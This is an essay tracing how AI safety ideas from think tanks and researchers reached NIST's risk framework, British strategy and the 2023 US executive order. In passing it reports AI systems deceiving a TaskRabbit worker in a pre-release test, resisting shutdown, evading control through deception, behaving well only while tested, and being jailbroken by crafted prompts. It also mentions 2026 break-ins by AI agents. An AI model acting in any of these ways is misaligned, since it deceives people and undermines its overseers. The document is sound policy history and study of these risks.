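Congress had already ordered part of what Arnold and Toner wanted when they published their accident brief in July 2021, so the brief can't have prompted the order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, required NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. This requirement led to the American government's main work on AI risk before ChatGPT. Arnold and Toner cited it and suggested that their proposed testbed could complement it.

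CSET and similar groups could still have influenced what NIST wrote. If an official text came before an explainer it resembles, the resemblance is either coincidence or a sign that the official text influenced the explainer. NIST published its drafts and the comments it received on them, so researchers can often distinguish documented influence, such as wording adopted from a submission, from mere resemblance.

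### What officials had already written

In November 2020 the White House budget office warned federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might "diverge from the underlying or original human intent". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, repeated the warning in its *Response to the request for Information*, which it sent to NIST in 2021. The budget office was describing a specification problem about a year before CSET published its brief on specification.

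Another early source was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through the defence act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, it was to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, was one of its 15 members. NSCAI's *Key Considerations* (2020), published that July, recommended practices for agencies and called for systems that were "trustworthy, understandable, reliable, and robust". It also covered making a running system's behaviour match the technical statement of its objectives. CSET's categories of robustness and specification are both recognisable here, but the commission used this shared wording first, five months before *Hacking AI* and a year before the accident brief.

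The commission's final report of March 2021 had a chapter on "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence that a system will work as intended. Engineers had long used the phrase to define assurance. According to the summary in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, leaders would not adopt AI systems that often failed or behaved unpredictably, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them.

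Arnold and Toner worried about accidents mainly because of the harm they would do. NSCAI worried that unreliable systems would hold back adoption, and its *Final Report Executive Summary* concludes that the country "must act now to field AI systems". Both concerns are reasons to test a system before deploying it, but they lead to different advice when testing is slow and a rival is about to deploy. An official who had read only NSCAI's report might have decided that delay was the greater danger.

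The commission's requests looked a lot like CSET's. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) summarised them, NIST should provide standards, performance measures and tools for judging AI models, and keep them up to date. Congress should also require risk and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. But NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January, already included the chapter on justified confidence six months before Arnold and Toner asked for standards and testing in their accident brief, so the brief had no part in it.

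CSET could also have influenced the commission through Matheny or through its earlier research, some of which the commission cited. In October 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also sent the commission a joint submission, which listed "harmful accidents", arms races and unintended escalation among the dangers to weigh against military advantage (GCRI, FLI and CHAI, 2020). There is good evidence that people who worried about AI safety had access to the commission, but much less that the explainers changed its report.

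The same problem of dates arises at the Pentagon. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and a May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, set out six themes for a plan to implement them. The plan itself, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, came out in June 2022 and gave offices specific tasks for putting the principles into practice. One principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, a kind of control that CSET's definition of assurance in *Key Concepts* left out. If a CSET publication did affect the plan, it was more likely the WestExec report on military testing than the safety series, because that report was about the Pentagon and came out in 2020.

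The military had a plan, but it was still working out how to test AI. In late September 2022, eighteen months after the commission's report, the Army was still asking experts how to achieve the confidence that the commission had called for. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises a three-day workshop held that month, which included a board that advises the Army on research.

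### How a sentence about catastrophic risk reached NIST

NIST began work on its framework by asking the public for information on 29 July 2021. In its reply, the Future of Life Institute said that one of the hardest problems was judging effects that were unlikely but very serious, and proposed two approaches. One was to add up small effects. For example, if a social network's recommendations radicalised only 0.1% of its 200 million users, that would be 200,000 people. The other was to make sure that increasingly powerful and general systems pursued the goals people intended, which researchers call alignment.

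That December the agency published NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), a short outline of its plans. One passage follows the institute's submission almost word for word:

| Future of Life Institute's submission | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|
| "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | The same words |
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
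| "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" | The same words |
| "evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

This is the clearest documented case before ChatGPT of a safety group's words entering an official American text. NIST removed the two most far-reaching terms, "existential" and "general". In its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), the Future of Life Institute thanked the agency for its "sensible inclusion" of ideas the institute had supplied. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also approved, and in its *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* it urged NIST not to "water it down".

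NIST then left the passage out of the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), published on 17 March. On 28 April, in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at Berkeley recommended restoring all or most of it. They argued that models such as GPT-3 had made the subject urgent. Companies could build many products on one such model, so a single weakness might cause failures in several critical industries at once. The model might also have abilities that nobody expected. The next day, in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) made the same request on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

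These comments may be less independent than they look. Barrett had posted on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, where catastrophic AI risk is a common concern, inviting anyone preparing comments to get in touch. Both submissions also used the same precedent, an older NIST guide to cybersecurity risk whose rating scale includes "catastrophic" effects. In June, Chaudhari (2022) made a similar argument in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, a post based on an anonymous comment to the agency.

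The precedent was weaker than it sounded. In the cybersecurity guide, a "severe or catastrophic" effect can be a major financial loss or serious damage to one organisation's assets, so a bad ransomware attack would count. The safety groups had much larger harms in mind, so the precedent showed only that NIST was willing to use the word "catastrophic".

NIST restored the word "catastrophic" in August. The second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) says that in some cases of the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", developers should safely halt both work on the system and its use until they have reduced the risks enough. The comments probably influenced this passage, since NIST said that the draft incorporated feedback. But the commenters had not proposed that sentence, and NIST's concept paper had already mentioned stopping development as a possible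 outcome of examining a system's risks.

The new sentence was stronger than the old one in one way, because it told developers, three months before ChatGPT, what to do about catastrophic risk. In the concept paper, NIST had only named that risk as hard to evaluate. Berkeley's researchers asked the agency to keep the sentence, and it did, with some changes. In the final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), developers should stop when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", and catastrophic risk is one of three examples.

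However, the developer decides what risk is unacceptable, because NIST let each organisation set its own tolerance wherever no law or industry rule did so. A company that thought the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million could continue, and so could a company that put it at one in a hundred and accepted that risk. The framework is also voluntary, so an official could quote the sentence to either company but couldn't use it to stop them.

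NIST did not restore alignment to the part of the framework on the challenges of managing AI risk, where both groups had wanted it. The final summary does seem to draw on the institute's submission, however. NIST wrote there that AI risks may be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, widespread or local, and large or small in their effects. The institute had listed the same four properties in the same order, but NIST added the opposite of each, so a phrase that had described a particular kind of danger now covers every possible risk.

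### What else NIST accepted

NIST received comments on the second draft from technology companies, trade associations, civil liberties groups and individuals. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists CSET, Accenture, Amazon Web Services and the American Civil Liberties Union among the commenters. Because so many people commented, a match between one request and the final text is weak evidence of influence unless the wording is distinctive.

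NIST adopted some of UC Berkeley's wording. NIST had written that organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks". UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) suggested saying that their efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and NIST used that exact phrase. CSET's requests are harder to match to NIST's text. The main ones appear in its *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 29 September 2022.

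| Request | Who made it | Final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the sentence on emergent risks | UC Berkeley | Adopted word for word |
| Mention "abuse/misuse" of models as well as use | UC Berkeley | Adopted almost word for word |
| Cover the environmental cost of large-scale AI | CSET | Added, though the Berkeley researchers had also raised environmental harm |
| Stop pairing terms such as "accountable and transparent" | CSET | Not adopted |
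| Consider other AI systems as possible "actors" | CSET | Not adopted |
| Make a system's generality part of judging whether to trust it | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |
| Add alignment, or "specification", as a guiding principle | Schuett and Anderljung | Not adopted |

The first two changes are small, but they are firm evidence that someone at NIST read the Berkeley comments closely, and they make it more likely that NIST also considered Berkeley's larger requests. CSET could point to general improvements, such as a clearer description of the framework's audience and more prominence for governance. It described these as "aligned with" its recommendations. That wording is fair, because other commenters may have asked for the same things.

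CSET's earlier comment, of 29 April, came closer to the subject of the accident brief. CSET (2022) told NIST that one failure could affect a whole society if enough people used the same system. Arnold and Toner had made the same point about systems with many copies, but CSET credited the argument to a NIST workshop and didn't mention the brief. It also wanted organisations to show in practice, not just on paper, that they could switch a system off or respond to an accident. The comment never mentioned catastrophic risk, which Schuett and Anderljung, writing the same day, called the most important thing missing from the draft.

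CSET had little success getting NIST to adopt the vocabulary it had been teaching. In April it asked NIST to rewrite the definitions of "explainable" and "interpretable". In machine learning, it said, an explainable system can give reasons for its answers, while an interpretable one has internal workings that people can understand. NIST's final text nearly reversed this, using explainability for the mechanisms inside the system and interpretability for the meaning of its output. An official who had learned the terms from CSET's brief on interpretability would have had to relearn them to use the framework.

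NIST also did not adopt the division into robustness, specification and assurance, although Schuett and Anderljung had recommended it. They credited the scheme to DeepMind and cited Rudner and Toner as evidence that it had become popular. If NIST had used it, that would have been good evidence of CSET's influence, because few other official texts did. NIST instead listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and fairness. In the second draft, it compared them with terms from the OECD, the European Union's proposed AI law and a 2020 American executive order. It took its definition of robustness, the ability to keep performing "under a variety of circumstances", from an international standard. NIST and CSET share the word only because both took it from engineers.

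The explainers reached NIST in one other way. UC Berkeley quoted Rudner and Toner's question about the perverse behaviour an objective might encourage, and proposed a version of it for the Playbook, a companion guide that suggests practical steps for using the framework. This documents the explainers' influence on people advising the government, but not on the government itself.

The Berkeley group had also prepared much more detailed advice on catastrophic risk. In their June 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues had written passages for NIST to use, and in September the group offered parts of them for the Playbook. The group listed warning signs that a system might cause a disaster: the same fault could affect several essential services, the model had many possible uses and misuses, it could help to improve AI itself, or its goals were poorly specified. These signs would have helped a company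 decide whether NIST's sentence about stopping applied to it. NIST's sentence doesn't include them, so NIST took up the group's concern but left out most of its method.

### One sentence in Britain

The evidence of influence is weaker in Britain. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther on how the country could prepare for extreme risks, including engineered diseases and advanced AI. *Future Proof* recommended that the government follow technical progress in AI more closely, hire more people with technical knowledge and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Three months later the government published its National AI Strategy, in which it said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

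Few governments had said anything so direct. The strategy also promised to assess long-term risks and review the government's technical expertise, which resembles one of the requests in *Future Proof*. But the order of publication and a shared concern don't document that the report influenced the strategy. A national strategy takes many months to write and passes through several departments, so officials may have drafted the sentence before the report came out in June. They could also have learned about the subject from researchers at Oxford, Cambridge or DeepMind. A draft from before June without the sentence, or an account by someone who helped write the strategy, would be much better evidence.

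The American explainers are an even less likely source of the terms "non-aligned" and "artificial general intelligence". Both terms referred to long-term concerns that CSET had mostly avoided, so a British official who had read only Arnold and Toner's brief would have had no reason to use them.

The sentence committed the British government to very little, but Schuett and Anderljung used it to try to influence the drafting of an American framework. They quoted it when they asked NIST to restore its passage on catastrophic risk, as evidence that policymakers were already worried.

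### What officials had when ChatGPT appeared

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the deadline for comments on NIST's second draft, and NIST published the final framework on 26 January 2023. NIST therefore wrote most of the text before officials had seen how the public would use a chatbot.

By then governments had a common vocabulary. Someone buying or overseeing an AI system could ask whether it was robust, secure and explainable, and point to a published definition of each term. The vocabulary was weakest on goals, because NIST had rejected both "alignment" and "specification". The framework covered unexpected abilities better than CSET's three categories did. NIST warned in the second draft that AI systems "may exhibit emergent properties", and Berkeley's researchers praised an appendix on how hard it is to predict the failures of large pre-trained models. In the final version NIST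 also noted that the developer of such a model and the company that deploys it may see its risks differently. An official who had read all this would have known some of the ways ChatGPT differed from the systems in Arnold and Toner's stories.

Officials had far less power to act on what they knew. Congress ordered NIST to write a framework but didn't require any company to use it. NIST stated in the second draft that the framework was "not a compliance mechanism". The National Security Commission could only make recommendations, and the Pentagon's plan applied only to the Pentagon. None of these documents gave a civilian agency the authority to inspect a language model before release.

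Money was also short. Arnold and Toner had been unsure how much research funding would follow from the 2021 defence act, and the Future of Life Institute had asked NIST to spend more on safety research itself. NIST also planned an online centre to help people apply the framework, but expected outsiders to contribute "the bulk" of the material, a sign of its limited means. This made sensible use of outside knowledge, but it favoured groups with the time and money to write for free, such as large companies and well-funded non-profits.

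The biggest gap was in testing. NIST organised its framework around four activities: Govern (assigning responsibility), Map (working out what could go wrong), Measure (assessing how serious it is) and Manage (dealing with it). The draft of the Playbook that NIST released in August 2022 covered only Govern and Map, with advice on Measure and Manage to come later. Agencies therefore had guidance on listing a system's risks before they had any on measuring them.

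NIST acknowledged in the second draft of its framework that current methods of measuring AI risk were "inadequate", and in the final version that experts had not agreed on reliable ones. Arnold and Toner's testbed might have helped with reliability. But to learn whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, an official would have needed biology experts and access to the model before its release. NIST told developers to stop if catastrophic risks were present, but had not yet explained how to determine whether they were.

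## Where did the 2023 case about frontier risk come from?

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or escaping human control. NIST's framework from January 2023 had neither a threshold nor such a list. Both were developed between January and October, mostly by AI companies and a small group of researchers who worked closely with them.

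### From a chatbot to a warning about extinction

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance on models that OpenAI already sold to programmers, but anyone with a web browser could try it. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was a bigger step. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, noted that GPT-3.5 had scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median.

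Later that March the Future of Life Institute, whose warning about catastrophic risk NIST had first copied and then dropped, published an open letter. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or control. Officials could already have read about competitive pressure and opaque models in CSET's briefs. But Arnold and Toner had written about particular products, such as a taxi or a missile defence system, while the signatories wanted to pause training before anyone had decided what a model would be used for.

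The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* argued that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" and could do so again. It didn't explain how anyone would know, before a model was finished, that it would be more powerful than GPT-4.

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them all, which people cannot do. Arnold and Toner had also seen a danger in copies, but they were concerned about a fault that every copy shares, while Hinton was worried about copies that work well.

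On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency to license the most capable models, along with independent audits and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave the example of a model that could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

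Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made that reading harder to sustain with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the Berkeley guidance on catastrophic risk that NIST had mostly passed over a year earlier. Unlike that guidance, which contained detailed procedures, the statement contained no argument or proposal. It had an effect because the people who ran the leading companies signed it, telling governments that their own product might cause human extinction.

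### Testing what a model can do

Altman's idea of testing for dangerous capabilities was already well developed when he presented it. That same month, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained how such tests could work. Ten of its 21 authors were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and non-profits, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. None came from CSET, CNAS or Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants in two February 2023 meetings, so the work had begun before GPT-4 came out.

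"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It recommends that developers test separately whether a model could cause such harm and whether it would. Testers answer the first question by looking for dangerous capabilities. The paper lists nine, including attacking computer networks, manipulating people, helping to obtain weapons, and spreading to other computers without help. Testers answer the second by examining the model's alignment, for example whether it resists being shut down, a problem researchers had studied since at least 2016.

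One rule connects the two answers. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals of its own. They would then need very strong evidence of safety before releasing it. They would test smaller models first and keep testing during training and after release, and a worrying result could be a reason to delay or pause training.

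Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether the models could spread by themselves. In one test, its staff used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Other testers checked whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals.

Shevlane and colleagues left out the danger of a model doing an important job badly, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were the right tools for it. All six robustness stories in the CSET accident brief, from the skin cancer app to the missile defence system, are about this danger. Shevlane and colleagues also left out structural risk, which one of them, Allan Dafoe, had helped to define in 2019. An official would have needed both the paper and the brief, since each covered much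 of what the other omitted.

Unlike Arnold and Toner, they saw that testing could itself do harm, because a badly run test of whether a model could spread might let it spread. They also worried that a model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and that officials might trust a good result too much. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came closer to their warning about harmful tests than to any of the twelve stories.

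Their reference list contains no CSET report, but it includes two reports that Helen Toner co-wrote with large groups of outside researchers: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and a 2020 report on how AI developers could make safety claims that others could check. Lohn also co-wrote the second. The think tanks' staff contributed to this discussion even where their employers' explainers were not part of it.

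### A definition and a number

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) turned these concerns into a proposal for law. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist were affiliated with CNAS, and others with Brookings, several universities, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and a law firm. Not every author endorsed every claim. Anderljung and another author, Jonas Schuett, had written to NIST the year before, asking it to restore its passage on catastrophic risk.

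They defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. "Foundation model" was itself a university term. Researchers at Stanford had introduced it in August 2021, a month after CSET's accident brief, for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues argued that ordinary regulation would fit such models badly, because it usually applies to a particular use. They gave three reasons:

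- **Dangerous abilities can appear without warning.** Users found that GPT-3 could solve harder problems if they told it to think step by step, long after its release.
- **Developers can't reliably prevent misuse.** People kept finding prompts that got around a model's safeguards.
- **Models spread quickly.** Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

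The first of these was disputed. As developers make a model larger, its average error falls smoothly, but its score on a particular task may stay near zero and then rise sharply. Critics replied that such jumps are often a "mirage" produced by how researchers score the task, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve about 0.1% of the sums. At 80% per digit it will solve 11%, and at 98% it will solve 82%.

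Anderljung and colleagues accepted that an ability that seems to appear suddenly on an all-or-nothing score can improve gradually on a smoother measure, but they thought this helped regulators less than it seemed to. The all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a car crashes. A smoother measure would give a warning only if researchers knew in advance which one to watch, and they usually don't. This is a strong reply where regulation is concerned, because officials have to decide what to do before the ability appears.

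They also needed a way to pick out models that nobody had yet tested. They suggested starting with computing power, because developers plan it carefully before training begins. They mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which perhaps no existing model had reached. A company would know before training whether its next model would exceed it. But the British paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and a developer could build it without reaching the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the scope would have to change over time, and that their definition was not yet precise enough for a regulation.

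Anderljung and colleagues cited several CSET publications, including the centre's tests of GPT-3 on disinformation and a brief co-written by Lohn on whether AI helps hackers or defenders more. They also used figures from Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* to help estimate that a very large training run would cost around $100 million or more. Lohn and Musser had forecast that growth in the computing power used for training would slow, and they proposed no safety rules. Anderljung and colleagues instead concluded that computing power was a good basis for a regulatory threshold, because the most capable models would still need enormous amounts of it even if growth slowed.

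They thanked Toner and CNAS's Paul Scharre for comments, but cited neither the CSET accident brief nor *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. They knew the original research well enough not to need an explainer on the difficulty of specifying what a model should do, and cited the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" instead.

### From the papers to the executive order

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for the ability to "self-replicate". The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available.

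Biden's order turned some of this into a legal duty to report, using a law on defence production. It applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models, and the definition closely resembles the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*:

| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)", quoting Stanford | "trained on broad data; generally uses self-supervision" |
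| Weapons | Lets "a non-expert" design and make biological or chemical weapons | Lowers the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
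| Disinformation | Highly persuasive and tailored to individuals | Not in the definition |
| Computing power | 10²⁶ operations as a possible starting point | 10²⁶ operations as an interim threshold |

The row on control is the best evidence of a connection. The word "robust" could have come from many sources, but two groups of writers are unlikely to have independently paired "deception" with "obfuscation" in such similar sentences. The order cites no source for this wording, so its drafters may have used the paper, an earlier draft of it, or another text that both groups had read. A drafter's recollection would settle the question. No passage in CSET's safety briefs is nearly as close to the order's wording.

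The definition doesn't mention disinformation, the subject of CSET's most relevant tests before ChatGPT, so a model that was good only at propaganda would not clearly have met it. Other parts of the order did touch on the subject. Companies also had to report any tests they had done on using software to "influence real or virtual events", and other provisions dealt with AI-generated images and text.

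Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster could train a model that met the reporting threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of capacity, which is closer to real use, it would take about 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, which covered some specialised systems that *Frontier AI Regulation* had left to other laws.

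### What happened to robustness, specification and assurance

None of the three words appears in the order's definition. "Robust" appears in the order's guiding principles, but it describes "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI, whereas CSET's briefs treated robustness as something a model should have. Other parts of CSET's lesson appear in plainer words. Biden wanted tests to help ensure that systems "function as intended", which covers much of what Rudner and Toner called specification, and he mentioned AI's "opacity", which made assurance difficult.

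British officials kept much more of the old scheme in the discussion paper they wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They wrote that frontier systems "are not robust" because they often fail in situations unlike their training data. They called preventing unintended goals an unsolved "specification problem" and warned of "specification and assurance gaps". They also criticised saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Rudner and Toner had used to introduce interpretability. An official who had read *Key Concepts* would have recognised most of the two or three pages that covered these problems.

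The 2023 case applied old terms to new dangers. CSET had explained robustness with photographs and road signs, but the British paper applied the term to safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack. A cleverly worded prompt could get past those safeguards, much as a slightly altered photograph could fool an image classifier. The paper also described frontier systems as "black boxes" to their developers, a term Rudner and Toner had objected to.

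That doesn't show that CSET was the source, because two of the expert reviewers could each have supplied or approved the terms without having read a CSET brief. William Isaac worked at DeepMind, which had devised the three categories, and John McDermid, an engineer at the University of York, had worked for years on assurance in aircraft and other safety-critical systems.

The British officials defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a leading model would count even if it were harmless. Under the American definition, a model had to be good at something dangerous, or easy to modify so that it was. The British definition is easier to apply, because a company can compare its model with others without first testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but it doesn't show which models need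 restrictions.

The paper sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It gave loss of control much more space than Arnold and Toner, who had covered it in a single sentence. The officials were still cautious. In passages quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, they reported that many experts thought loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", but also called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

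The summit's participants were similarly divided between present and future. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, led the discussion of loss of control. Her summary, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long-term plans. That was no longer true of the leading agents by 2026.

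The British government had meanwhile adopted the phrase "dangerous capabilities". GO-Science, its science office, used it in a companion report on future risks after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The consultation began within weeks of GPT-4's release. The government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes a third report, which drew partly on intelligence assessments. With more time, the government might have relied more on existing explainers, but it could ask the researchers directly.

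### Were these old ideas?

A sceptic could say that 2023 produced hardly any new ideas, because academics and laboratories had worked out the case years before and the think tanks had failed to pass it on.

The sceptic has good evidence about loss of control. Anderljung and colleagues warned that future models might deceive their users, and the six works they cited in support all came out before ChatGPT. These included *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* came out in April 2021, three months before the accident brief. CSET could have told officials about any of these three. But the other three appeared between June and September 2022, too late for the accident brief and most of *Key Concepts*.

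The answer is different for other parts of the case:

| Element | Earlier source | What 2023 added |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Stanford's work on foundation models (2021) | Rules for the model itself, whatever its use |
| Dangerous capabilities | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018); CSET's tests of GPT-3 (2021) | A list that included weapons and self-copying |
| Testing before release | The 2020 report on checkable claims | Published tests of whether GPT-4 could spread by itself |
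| Computing-power thresholds | Lohn and Musser's estimates (2022) | A number in an official order |
| Loss of control | Research on shutting systems down (2016); *Human Compatible* (2019) | A place in the government's definition |
| Extinction | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Public support from the heads of the companies |

The evidence on weapons was especially recent. In 2022 researchers used a specialised drug-discovery program to find toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues cited work from 2023 on whether language models could help with chemistry or dangerous biology. CSET could not have passed this evidence on in 2021 because it did not exist yet.

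The think tanks had also passed on more than the sceptic acknowledges, through CSET's tests of GPT-3, Lohn and Musser's paper on computing power and the Berkeley guidance. The sceptic's complaint is fair about CSET's safety briefs, the texts most likely to teach a beginner, but not about the think tanks as a group.

Companies also knew things that no outside researcher could have reported. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board as well as at CSET, saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about nine months before its release. In the podcast interview *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (Clearer Thinking, 2025), she remembered it as "pretty mind-blowing". As a board member, she could hardly have described an unreleased product in a CSET brief. That summer, NIST was still collecting comments on its framework, and the public had not yet seen ChatGPT.

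### What changed officials' minds

Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the clearest first-hand account from the White House. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He and Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which Reed said gave the president plenty more to worry about. Blumenthal opened the Senate hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written.

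British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The government had already mentioned "non-aligned" AI in its 2021 strategy, but at this meeting the prime minister heard about the danger from the people building the systems.

All these accounts involve a demonstration or a conversation with someone from the industry, and nobody in them credits a think tank's report. That is weak evidence against the explainers, because politicians rarely mention what their staff have read, and a film makes a better story than a briefing paper. The accounts do fit a recommendation by Shevlane and colleagues that researchers use videos or interactive demonstrations to show officials worrying abilities.

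A survey gives broader evidence, though not about national leaders. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023. They got complete answers from 524 officials in the first survey and 504 in the second:

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
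|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation was probably real, because samples of this size would seldom differ by more than about six percentage points by chance. A change in party balance can't explain the rise either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less likely to favour regulation, and this should have lowered overall support a little.

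The cause of the rise is less certain. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year, so they could not observe whether any individual changed their mind. They also could not rule out other influences, since image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became public in the same period. And more than half of the officials had wanted regulation before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT would have strengthened an existing opinion.

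The officials were also worried without feeling well informed. Across both years, just over half said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 30% said they did. When asked about particular policies, 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". The explainers used similar language, but the researchers wrote the question, so the result doesn't show that officials would have used those words themselves. The questions were about AI in general, so we can't tell from the answers whether anyone was thinking of a frontier model.

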